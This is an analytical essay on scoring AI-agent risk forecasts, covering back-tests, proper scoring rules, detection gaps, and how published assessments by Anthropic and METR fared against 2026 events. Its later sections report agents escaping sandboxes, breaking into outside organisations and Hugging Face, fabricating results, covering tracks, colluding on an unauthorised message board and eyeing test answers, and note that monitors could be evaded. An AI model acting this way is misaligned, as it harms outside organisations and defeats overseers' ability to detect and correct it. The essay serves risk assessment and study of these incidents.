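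The problem is worse if the assessor is an AI model, because its training data may contain the incidents. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can benefit from text written after the cut-off date even if that text doesn't contain the test question. Suppose the Replit deletion prompts many articles that advise firms to separate their test and production databases. A model trained on those articles may list the hazard without having read about Replit.

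Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out, language models can't reliably tell when they learned something. Web access can also leak later information, since a search limited to old pages may return versions updated since then. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) therefore recommends data preserved as it stood at the time. For a back-test, the insurer could give the model archived documents and disable its web search.

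The simplest way to prevent leakage through training is to count only incidents disclosed after the model's training ended, but this may leave very few. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* proposes estimating how much leakage improves the score and correcting for it. The insurer could make a rough correction with a checklist written before any of the incidents. Suppose the AI assessor covers 80% of the incidents from before its training ended and 60% of the later ones, while the checklist covers 70% and 62%. The checklist's 8-point drop suggests that the later incidents are harder to foresee, which might explain 8 points of the AI's 20-point drop. The other 12 points could be leakage. This estimate assumes that the later incidents are harder for the AI and the checklist to the same degree.

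Training data could affect replications in a similar way, because a model that recognises a famous incident might avoid repeating it. Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident for 12 of the 108. Current models caused harm with the hazard present, and a control was available for comparison, in 7 of these 12 replications and 48 of the other 96. These rates show no sign that recognition changed the results, but 12 cases are too few to rule it out.

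Selective disclosure affects every back-test that relies on public incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an incident count depends on how often harm occurs, how widely people use the systems and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The reporting laws they examined leave most AI deployments uncovered and don't guarantee that the public will see the reports. News-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

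A back-test therefore measures coverage of the incidents people disclosed. If only one in five incidents becomes public, the insurer's 60 incidents come from a total of 300. The consultants matched 45 of the public ones but might have matched any number of the other 240, so their coverage of all incidents could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The insurer could narrow this range by requiring the firms it insures to report every incident confidentially.

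Voluntary reports also tend to favour events that people noticed and survived, and to under-represent catastrophes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) compares hazard scenarios from a language model with reports to a voluntary aviation safety system, and warns of this bias in the reports. The scenarios were based on the same reports, so the comparison couldn't reveal a type of accident missing from them.

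Vague matching inflates coverage even when the incidents are representative. A coder who already knows that an agent deleted a database may count "insufficient oversight of agent actions" as a prediction of it. To test the matching rule, the insurer can secretly include a hazard list for an unrelated system, such as a chatbot that handles refunds, among the lists being coded. If that list also appears to cover half of the coding-agent incidents, the rule is too loose.

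Assessors can also get high coverage by writing very long lists. A list of 5,000 entries would probably match nearly every incident, but no engineer could act on them all. The insurer should ask the consultants to rank their entries and should report the coverage of, say, the first 20. Suppose the consultants' first 20 entries match 36 of the 60 incidents, while the first 20 on the checklist match 24. The analysis would clearly be useful to a firm with time for only 20 fixes, even though the full lists have almost the same coverage.

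Treating every unmatched entry as a false alarm would be unfair because, as the aviation researchers note, a scenario can be plausible even if it differs from all past events. Limiting the number of entries penalises an analyst for taking up the reader's time, and it doesn't require assuming that the unmatched hazards are unreal.

### Google's four incidents

These checks are well suited to Google's claim that its two-engineer STPA pilot would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius cites the claim as evidence that modest effort can bring early benefits.

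The clearest weakness is hindsight, because Google's engineers could easily have known about the incidents already. Two people did the analysis, so leakage through AI training is not an issue.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a 2021 outage that shows what such a match might look like. An automated system at Google reduced the computing quota of services that seemed to need less than they had. It received a much too low figure for a critical service's resource use and calculated a smaller quota. As a precaution, the system waited several weeks before applying the reduction, but nobody received notice of it. When the smaller quota took effect, it caused a significant outage.

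An STPA of this system found that wrong usage data could lead it to shrink a quota while working as designed. This scenario is specific and would count as a full match under a strict rule. Falzone and Treynor Sloss plausibly suggest that ordinary reviews might have missed it because engineers had focused on the algorithm that adjusts quotas and understood the incoming data less well. But they don't say whether the analysis took place before the outage. They write that the scenario "quickly jumped out to us", which would be much less impressive if they already knew what had gone wrong.

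The claim that Mylius quotes also includes no count of misses, and Google chose which result to publish. Preventing four major incidents would be remarkable if the relevant systems had five, but if they had forty, the analysis would have missed most of them.

Even after an analysis identifies the cause of a possible incident, someone still has to take the warning seriously, design a fix and apply it in time. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software reliability, argues that all such work only improves the odds, even though people often ask how many past incidents a technique would have prevented. If there were only four candidate incidents and each fix succeeded or failed independently, each fix would need about an 84% chance of success to make it more likely than not that all four would have been prevented.

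Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios by applying STPA to some of its most complex systems, and that engineers could act on them before they led to an outage. This is good evidence that the method finds problems engineers consider worth fixing. Google, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, likewise credits STPA with discovering previously unknown issues. But with hundreds of scenarios, a few matches with past incidents would be less surprising. There is also no comparison with two engineers who spent the same time on an ordinary review.

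The claim that the pilot would have prevented at least four incidents is therefore plausible but untested. Google could test it more easily than most companies, because its engineers write detailed reports on outages that never become public. It could ask one team to analyse a system with STPA and another to review it by its usual methods for the same number of hours, with each team ranking the problems it found. Google could then freeze both lists, wait a year, and have people who hadn't worked on either list match them to every major outage of that system.

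## How a risk prediction is scored when the harm is rare

Back-tests use incidents that have already happened, so they always risk hindsight bias. An insurer can avoid this by collecting predictions now and scoring them later, but only if later events could prove the predictions wrong. For example, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", which would be consistent with either a decade without incidents or a catastrophe next month.

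### Turning a phrase into a forecast

Suppose the booking company has moved its backups to a separate account, and its assessor now writes, "The risk that the agent loses clinic records is very low." Before anyone can score this sentence, the assessor has to commit to some details:

| Part | What the forecast specifies | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes or corrupts clinic records, and the company can't restore them | Whether a deletion that the backups repaired counts |
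| Population of agents | The coding agent on the build server, with its model, tools and permissions as of 31 December 2026 | Whether a chatbot added in March counts |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | Whether a loss in 2029 counts |
| Exposure | About 24,000 tasks | What to do if the company hardly uses the agent |
| Probability | 2% | What "very low" means |
| Resolution criterion | The rule below | Who decides, when and on what evidence |

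A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. The company could write this one:

> The answer is yes if the database logs show that a command from the agent deleted or altered at least one clinic's records in 2027, and the company failed to restore the previous night's version within 72 hours of discovering the damage. Commands that an engineer typed on the agent's advice don't count. An engineer from the insurer, who had no part in the assessment, decides the answer on 31 March 2028, so that damage discovered late still counts. If the logs needed to decide are missing, the forecast remains unresolved. If the agent's model, tools or permissions change, the forecast covers only the tasks before the change.

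Stating the exposure, the number of tasks a prediction covers, allows the probability to be adjusted if the agent changes early. If the prediction is a 2% chance of harm over 24,000 tasks and the company gives the agent a new tool after 6,000, the probability to score is 1 − 0.98^(1/4), or about 0.5%.

The same agent can also look safe or dangerous depending on how many tasks and firms are counted. A 2% chance of a loss over a year's 24,000 tasks is less than one in a million per task, but a thousand firms with the same risk would suffer about 20 losses a year. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

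### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

Let p be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both. If the agent loses the records, the 2% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 and a log score of −ln 0.02 = 3.91. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.0004 and 0.02. (Some authors double the Brier score and reverse its sign, which turns 0.96 into −1.92 but leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.)

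Both scores reward an assessor for reporting an honest probability. Suppose the assessor believes the probability is q but reports p. The Brier score the assessor should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assessor can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, which is again the minimum. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls a score strictly proper if only the honest report gives the best expected score.

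Some reasonable-looking scores give assessors a reason to report something other than what they believe. If the company scored forecasts by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an assessor who believed the risk was 2% would expect to do best by reporting zero. Even an honest forecast can be inaccurate, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out, because the assessor's belief may be wrong.

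The two scores treat small probabilities very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

When a rare harm occurs, the Brier score penalizes an assessor who gave it a 2% chance almost as much as one who called it impossible. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of losing the records is 2%, a forecast of zero raises the average score by (0 − 0.02)² = 0.0004 above the best possible, while a forecast of 5% raises it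 by 0.0009. Lower scores are better, so the forecast of zero ranks higher, even though a company that believed it would have no reason to keep backups.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log scores for very unlikely catastrophes. It advises against punishing underestimates more than overestimates, even though missing a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm, because it favors getting honest forecasts and letting decision-makers weigh the two kinds of error afterwards. An uneven penalty would reward assessors for exaggerating. If the Brier score were multiplied by ten whenever the event happened, an assessor who believed the probability was 2% would get the best expected score by reporting 17%.

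With the log score, one surprise can dominate a forecaster's record. A loss after a 2% forecast adds about as much penalty as 194 years without a loss, also forecast at 2%, so a ranking based on a few forecasts depends heavily on luck. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores, and expressing no preference if the data don't show a clear difference.

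### How little a quiet record proves

A deployment-year is one agent in use for one year. Suppose the insurer observes 30 deployment-years of similar coding agents without a permanent loss. One assessor had put the yearly risk at 10%, and another at 1%. The chance of a loss-free record is 0.9^30 = 0.042 under the first forecast and 0.99^30 = 0.740 under the second, so the record favors the 1% rate by a factor of about 17. The log scores give the same comparison. They total 3.16 for the first forecast and 0.30 for the second, and the difference of 2.86 is the natural logarithm of 17.4.

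This is useful evidence but far from proof. An insurer that had thought the 10% rate four times as likely as the 1% rate would now think the 1% rate about four times as likely. A single loss in the next deployment-year would cut the ratio from 17 to less than 2, because the first assessor gave that loss a probability ten times higher than the second did.

Smaller rates are much harder to tell apart. Each quiet deployment-year favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After 30 of them, the ratio is 1.3. To reach a ratio of 20, the insurer needs:

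ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = about 331 incident-free deployment-years

The insurer may also want to know how high the rate could still be. If r is the yearly rate and n the number of deployment-years, the chance of a quiet record is (1 − r)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

r = about 3/n, because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small

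Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. Applied to AI agents, the rule gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly rate of a harm that has not yet occurred, which is about 3 divided by the number of deployment-years observed. Thirty deployment-years without the harm give a bound of about 10%. A bound of 1% requires about 300, and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

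The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the bound can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. The 95% means that a rate above the bound would have produced a record with no observed harm at most 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

An insurer with other evidence may need fewer deployment-years without harm. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of driverless cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues let assessors state a limited prior belief and then calculate with the least favourable assumptions that fit it. Suppose the insurer is 80% sure, from an agent's design, that the yearly rate of harm is at most 0.1%. The worst case puts the remaining 20% probability on a rate just above 1%. After 30 deployment-years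 without harm, the insurer could be 84% sure that the rate is no higher than 1%, and 95% sure after about 172. But the initial 80% comes from an analysis of the design, which is the kind of judgement the insurer set out to test.

All these calculations assume that every deployment-year carries the same risk and that losses occur independently. The driverless-car study assumes the same of each mile driven, but uses separate failure rates before and after a major software update or a move to a new environment. Companies often change their agents. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a blog post from a vendor of risk software, recommends a new assessment whenever an agent gains a tool, a wider permission or another agent it can call. If the insured firms switched to a new model after 20 of their 30 deployment-years without a loss, only the last 10 apply to the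 agents they use now, and the upper bound rises from about 10% to 26%.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose the model's developer releases a bad update one year in twenty, and half of all deployments then lose data. The average rate is 2.5% per deployment-year. An insurer that watches 300 deployments for one calendar year has a 95% chance of seeing no loss. If it sees none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%, which is below the average rate.

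### Scoring the steps that lead to harm

The steps towards a loss usually happen more often than the loss itself, so the company can score them sooner. The assessor's 2% might combine the first two factors of the company's earlier estimate with new figures for detection and response:

| Claim | Forecast | How the company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent writes and runs a destructive command in one task in 1,000 | Count such commands in the shell logs |
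| Access | One such command in 50 reaches the live database | Replay the commands in a disposable copy of the system |
| Detection | Engineers overlook one deletion in 50 until the good backups have expired | Delete dummy records unannounced and time the response |
| Response | One restore in 50 fails | Run restore drills after letting the agent try to damage a copy of the backups |

With 24,000 tasks a year, the first two claims imply 24 destructive commands and 0.48 deletions of live data. A deletion becomes permanent if detection or response fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%. That gives 0.019 permanent losses a year, or roughly a 2% chance of one in a given year.

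Three months of logs should contain about six destructive commands. If they contain 30, the company knows by April that the first claim is wrong. The later claims take longer to check because the rule of three applies to them too. After 50 successful restore drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%, but the company can run a drill every night to gather evidence faster.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The program starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, looks for similar prompts with even more extreme answers, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes at each of three stages, the overall probability is one in a thousand, but the program only has to measure probabilities of one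 in ten. The estimates apply only to the artificial set of prompts, not to real use.

Each stage of that method samples only from cases that passed the previous one. The booking company should likewise test detection and response in situations where the agent has already reached the live database, because whatever led it there may also have disabled an alarm. Otherwise, every step could pass its own test even though the product of the probabilities is far too low.

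The insurer can also score near misses, such as deletions of live data that the backups repair. On the assessor's figures, a hundred similar firms should together expect about 46 near misses and two permanent losses a year. If 150 near misses occur in a year, the assessor has underestimated the probability of the early steps, even if no firm loses any records. Nuclear regulators track precursors to reactor accidents for similar reasons.

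Near-miss records also have to show the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene. They found that a log of failures without their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A safety gate for an agent can fail by blocking a harmless command or by allowing a destructive one, and a log that counts both as failures doesn't show which occurred. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Likewise, the insurer should count a blocked command as a near miss only if a replay shows that it would have done damage.

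When a company heeds a warning, no one can check the forecast of what would have happened if it had ignored it. An insurer with many clients can test such forecasts by tracking both the firms that heed the warning and the firms that don't. For example, the assessor could forecast a 20% chance of a loss for firms that keep a broad credential and 1% for firms that narrow it, and the insurer could compare each forecast with the share of firms in that group that had a loss. However, firms that ignore the warning may be careless in other ways, which would make the broad credential look more dangerous than it is. If the insurer can help only some firms narrow their credentials at first, it could choose them at random to remove this bias.

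### Why success with small events may not carry over

An assessor can predict every common problem accurately and still be wrong about the disaster, because the two may have different causes. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 tickets an agent handles are routine, and on each of these it has a one in ten million chance of permanently deleting live data. The remaining ticket involves moving data between databases, where the chance is one in a hundred. About 99% of the risk then comes from database moves, which a sample of 500 tickets would miss 61% of the time, and accurate forecasts about routine tickets provide almost no evidence about that risk.

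*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a similar problem in a more formal method. Researchers score each test input by how close it came to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the highest scores to the worst failures in deployment. This can work even when the tests contain no failures, but the forecast may be inaccurate if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which is based on replayed conversations. Eshra and colleagues note that this simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare events.

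Suppose one assessor gives each of ten disasters a 2% chance, another gives each 0.01%, and none happens. Their total log scores differ by 0.20. If an everyday event then happens that one assessor put at 60% and the other at 70%, that alone changes the difference by 0.15. An overall average would therefore depend mostly on everyday events, and readers can miss how the assessors did on rare severe harms. The insurer should report scores for those harms separately, even if there are too few to rank anyone.

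In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and skilled forecasters predicted threats to humanity. After 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Short-term scores therefore can't yet be used to tell whose long-term estimates are right. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

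### Incidents that nobody noticed

A record with no incidents may also mean that incidents occurred but nobody detected them. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published, and neither had noticed the access.

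In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A prediction of no such incident in the first quarter of 2026 would have appeared correct in April and still at the end of July. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

A record with no reported incidents is much weaker evidence of low risk if people miss some incidents. If they detect only one in five, a true rate of 10% looks like 2%, and a true rate of 1% looks like 0.2%. Thirty deployment-years without a reported incident then favour the lower rate by a factor of 1.7 instead of 17, and the upper bound on the true rate rises from about 10% to nearly 50%.

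When a firm monitors its agents poorly, the incidents it misses can also improve the scores of assessors who underestimate the risk. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the firm detects only one incident in five, so the recorded rate is 2%. An assessor who forecasts 1% will on average get better Brier and log scores than one who correctly forecasts 10%, because 1% is closer to the recorded rate.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part, and for how long. The booking company can measure its own thoroughness by staging harmless incidents, such as deleting dummy records, without telling the people who monitor the agent. If they catch 4 of 20 staged incidents, the insurer should publish that figure beside the assessor's score. The insurer should also reopen a resolved forecast when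 new evidence appears.

Staged deletions can't show how often the company would catch an agent that hides its actions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that the AI models researchers use to spot harmful behaviour make mistakes, and that a capable enough misaligned system could evade them. The true detection rate for sabotage may therefore be well below the rate the company measures.

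## What happened to published predictions about AI agents

Several published assessments of AI agents are now old enough to compare with later events. An event confirms a claim if it was much more likely to happen if the claim is true than if it is false, and refutes the claim if it was much less likely. An event that was about equally likely either way is not evidence for or against the claim. The scope of each claim also matters, because developers release new models every few months and a verdict on one model doesn't apply to the next.

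### The "very low" risk of sabotage

Anthropic rated sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These ratings can now be compared with the four break-ins at outside organisations that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026.

The tests instructed the models to hack into simulated targets. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, notes that the prompt described an offline simulation, but the outside supplier's test environment had live internet access. Siddik treats such details as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the events. TheZvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, attributes the open connection to a miscommunication and reports that the models at first mistook the real companies for part of the test. One model uploaded a malicious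 software package that passed security scans and was downloaded 15 times.

Neither of Anthropic's two sabotage reports covered the models in the first three incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) identifies them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. But the fourth incident took place in January 2026, a month before the second report, so a model that one of the reports covered may well have been responsible.

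Even so, the four break-ins do not contradict the main conclusion. Under the pilot report's definition, sabotage must go against the developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. These models were following an instruction to hack, and no catastrophe followed. That absence is weak evidence of low risk, however, since a year without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance even if the yearly risk were 10%.

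The premises behind that conclusion are easier to check. The pilot report relied on many people, roughly 25 technical staff at minimum, being able to see what the model was doing. The number may have stayed well above 25 throughout, but the January incident was in the transcripts for about seven months before anyone noticed it. The number of people who can look is a poor predictor of whether anyone will, at least in tests that another company hosts. A forecast that staff would notice any unauthorised access within 24 hours would have been more useful, and the January incident would have refuted it.

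Another premise was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between interactions. The incidents provide little evidence about this premise. The internal model recognised that its target was real and stopped. TheZvi describes Opus 4.7 inconsistently, writing in a heading that the model realised its target was real and kept going, but in the text that it failed to realise this, probably through rationalisation. The model was willing to harm outsiders to finish a task if the heading is right, and misjudged its situation if the text is right. Neither version requires a hidden goal that lasts from one conversation to the next.

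METR's confidence in its verdict on the February report came partly from the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without major incidents. METR published that review on 12 March 2026, according to its *Featured Research*. Nobody knew then that a Claude model had already broken into an outside organisation during a test in January. Because the break-in happened in a test, it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it does make a few weeks without major incidents look like weaker evidence.

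Anthropic's higher rating of August 2026 covered newer models, so it is no admission that the February rating was wrong.

### Rogue deployments and the attack on Hugging Face

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 came closer to anticipating an event. METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

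The evidence included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra privileges, fabricated results and tried to cover their tracks.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months after the report came out, while taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. TheZvi quotes Hugging Face's forensic report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy server they used to download software packages. They then took over a sandbox at another company and, from there, exploited Hugging Face's dataset-processing system in two ways, one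 that exposed passwords and access tokens and another that let them run their own code.

The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. The only customer content they accessed was test solutions in five datasets, and Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) later found that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Both motives relate to the test rather than to escaping human control.

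METR's predictions matched events more closely on detection than on scale or likelihood. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, METR found that the companies' monitoring had exploitable weaknesses and that the agents could not withstand a serious investigation. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Once Hugging Face's staff fought back, however, they recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox and decoded most of the encrypted commands.

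The scale is harder to compare. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the rogue deployments it considered plausible "minimal". METR's August investigation counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. That sounds like more than a minimal deployment, but the report's conclusion gives no numbers to compare it with. The message board does fit the report's warning about collusion, which Secure AI Now mentions.

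"Plausibly" can mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance, so someone who had expected no attack in 2026 and someone who had expected one within weeks could both have accepted METR's wording. It is also debatable whether the attack was a rogue deployment, because METR's one-sentence definition can be read in two ways. OpenAI had started the agents itself for an authorised test, but had not authorised what they did afterwards. A reader who cares about unauthorised activity would probably count the attack as one, while a reader who requires agents to run on machines outside their developer's control might not.

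The attack is therefore good evidence that agents can do what METR considered plausible, although the agents involved, which The Decoder names as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, were newer than the February and March models METR had assessed. The attack is a weaker test of the rise in robustness. The agents encrypted their commands and moved between short-lived sandboxes, which would help a rogue deployment survive, but nobody has reported that they tried to keep running after the test.

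METR deserves only part of the credit for foresight, because anyone who knew of 44 incidents in which agents had misbehaved could have predicted more of them. TheZvi also reports that OpenAI had received repeated warnings and that its models had regularly escaped from sandboxes. A simple forecast based on this history would probably have missed the size of the attack and the choice of an outside victim, but METR's published conclusion doesn't specify those either.

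METR's arrangement with the companies also limits what the report's record can show. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Some of those claims may have been right, so the published record may understate METR's foresight. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment in late 2026, which would be much easier to score if it included numerical predictions.

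### Automated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research with catastrophic results as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states in a footnote that this claim doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The claim therefore didn't cover every model Anthropic was using by that spring.

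METR returned to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate, quoted by TheZvi, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the current speedup to AI (about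 80%, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Most of the models behind these numbers were newer than Opus 4.6. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The findings therefore do not change the February rating, because it concerned older models and because faster research is not itself a catastrophe.

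Anthropic's supporting argument, that Opus 4.6 could not readily replace an entry-level researcher, has held up better than the survey behind it. Even in October, with stronger models available, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. This makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher in the spring, but it doesn't make the survey any more informative.

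The same finding supports the objection METR (2026) raised in May that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If the new estimate is right, that acceleration happened within months. An assessor who watched only for AI replacing researchers would have missed it.

METR also compared Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with the internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

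Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase must plausibly come from AI. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

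The published measurements aren't enough to decide between them. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 is well inside the interval. The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it used data on unreleased models. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

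Outsiders can't recalculate the result, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details would help others go faster, and promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Readers could then compare two assessments of the same company, though the two wouldn't be independent, since both would use Anthropic's data.

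### What researchers had expected

TheZvi writes that METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's forecast looks too low compared with METR's estimate of 2, but it would be roughly right if the true speedup were 1.3, METR's lower figure.

METR's staff had also been cautious in the spring. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they were thinking of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them. That research was a good reason to distrust the respondents' impressions, but it may have made METR's staff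 slower to accept a large effect once there was one.

Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was comparable in quality and length. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

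Kwa's figure sounds like METR's later estimate but measures something else. A model's capabilities improve through more computing power and through better methods, and researchers affect only the methods. Suppose each source once contributed half of all progress. To double the total while the contribution from computing power stays the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

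If methods had contributed two thirds, a factor of 2.5 would be enough. Allowing for more uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that speeding up methods by some factor takes the square of that factor in labour:

2² to 3² = 4 to 9

As researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more help to keep the same pace, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10. In the same model, if AI doubles a researcher's output, methods improve √2 ≈ 1.41 times as fast, and total progress is only 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or about 1.2, times as fast. Kwa's lower bound is therefore compatible with the modest overall speedup that Greenblatt expected.

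Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees reported a factor of about 12 for themselves, close to her 10. The match only weakly supports her model because the employees were answering informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

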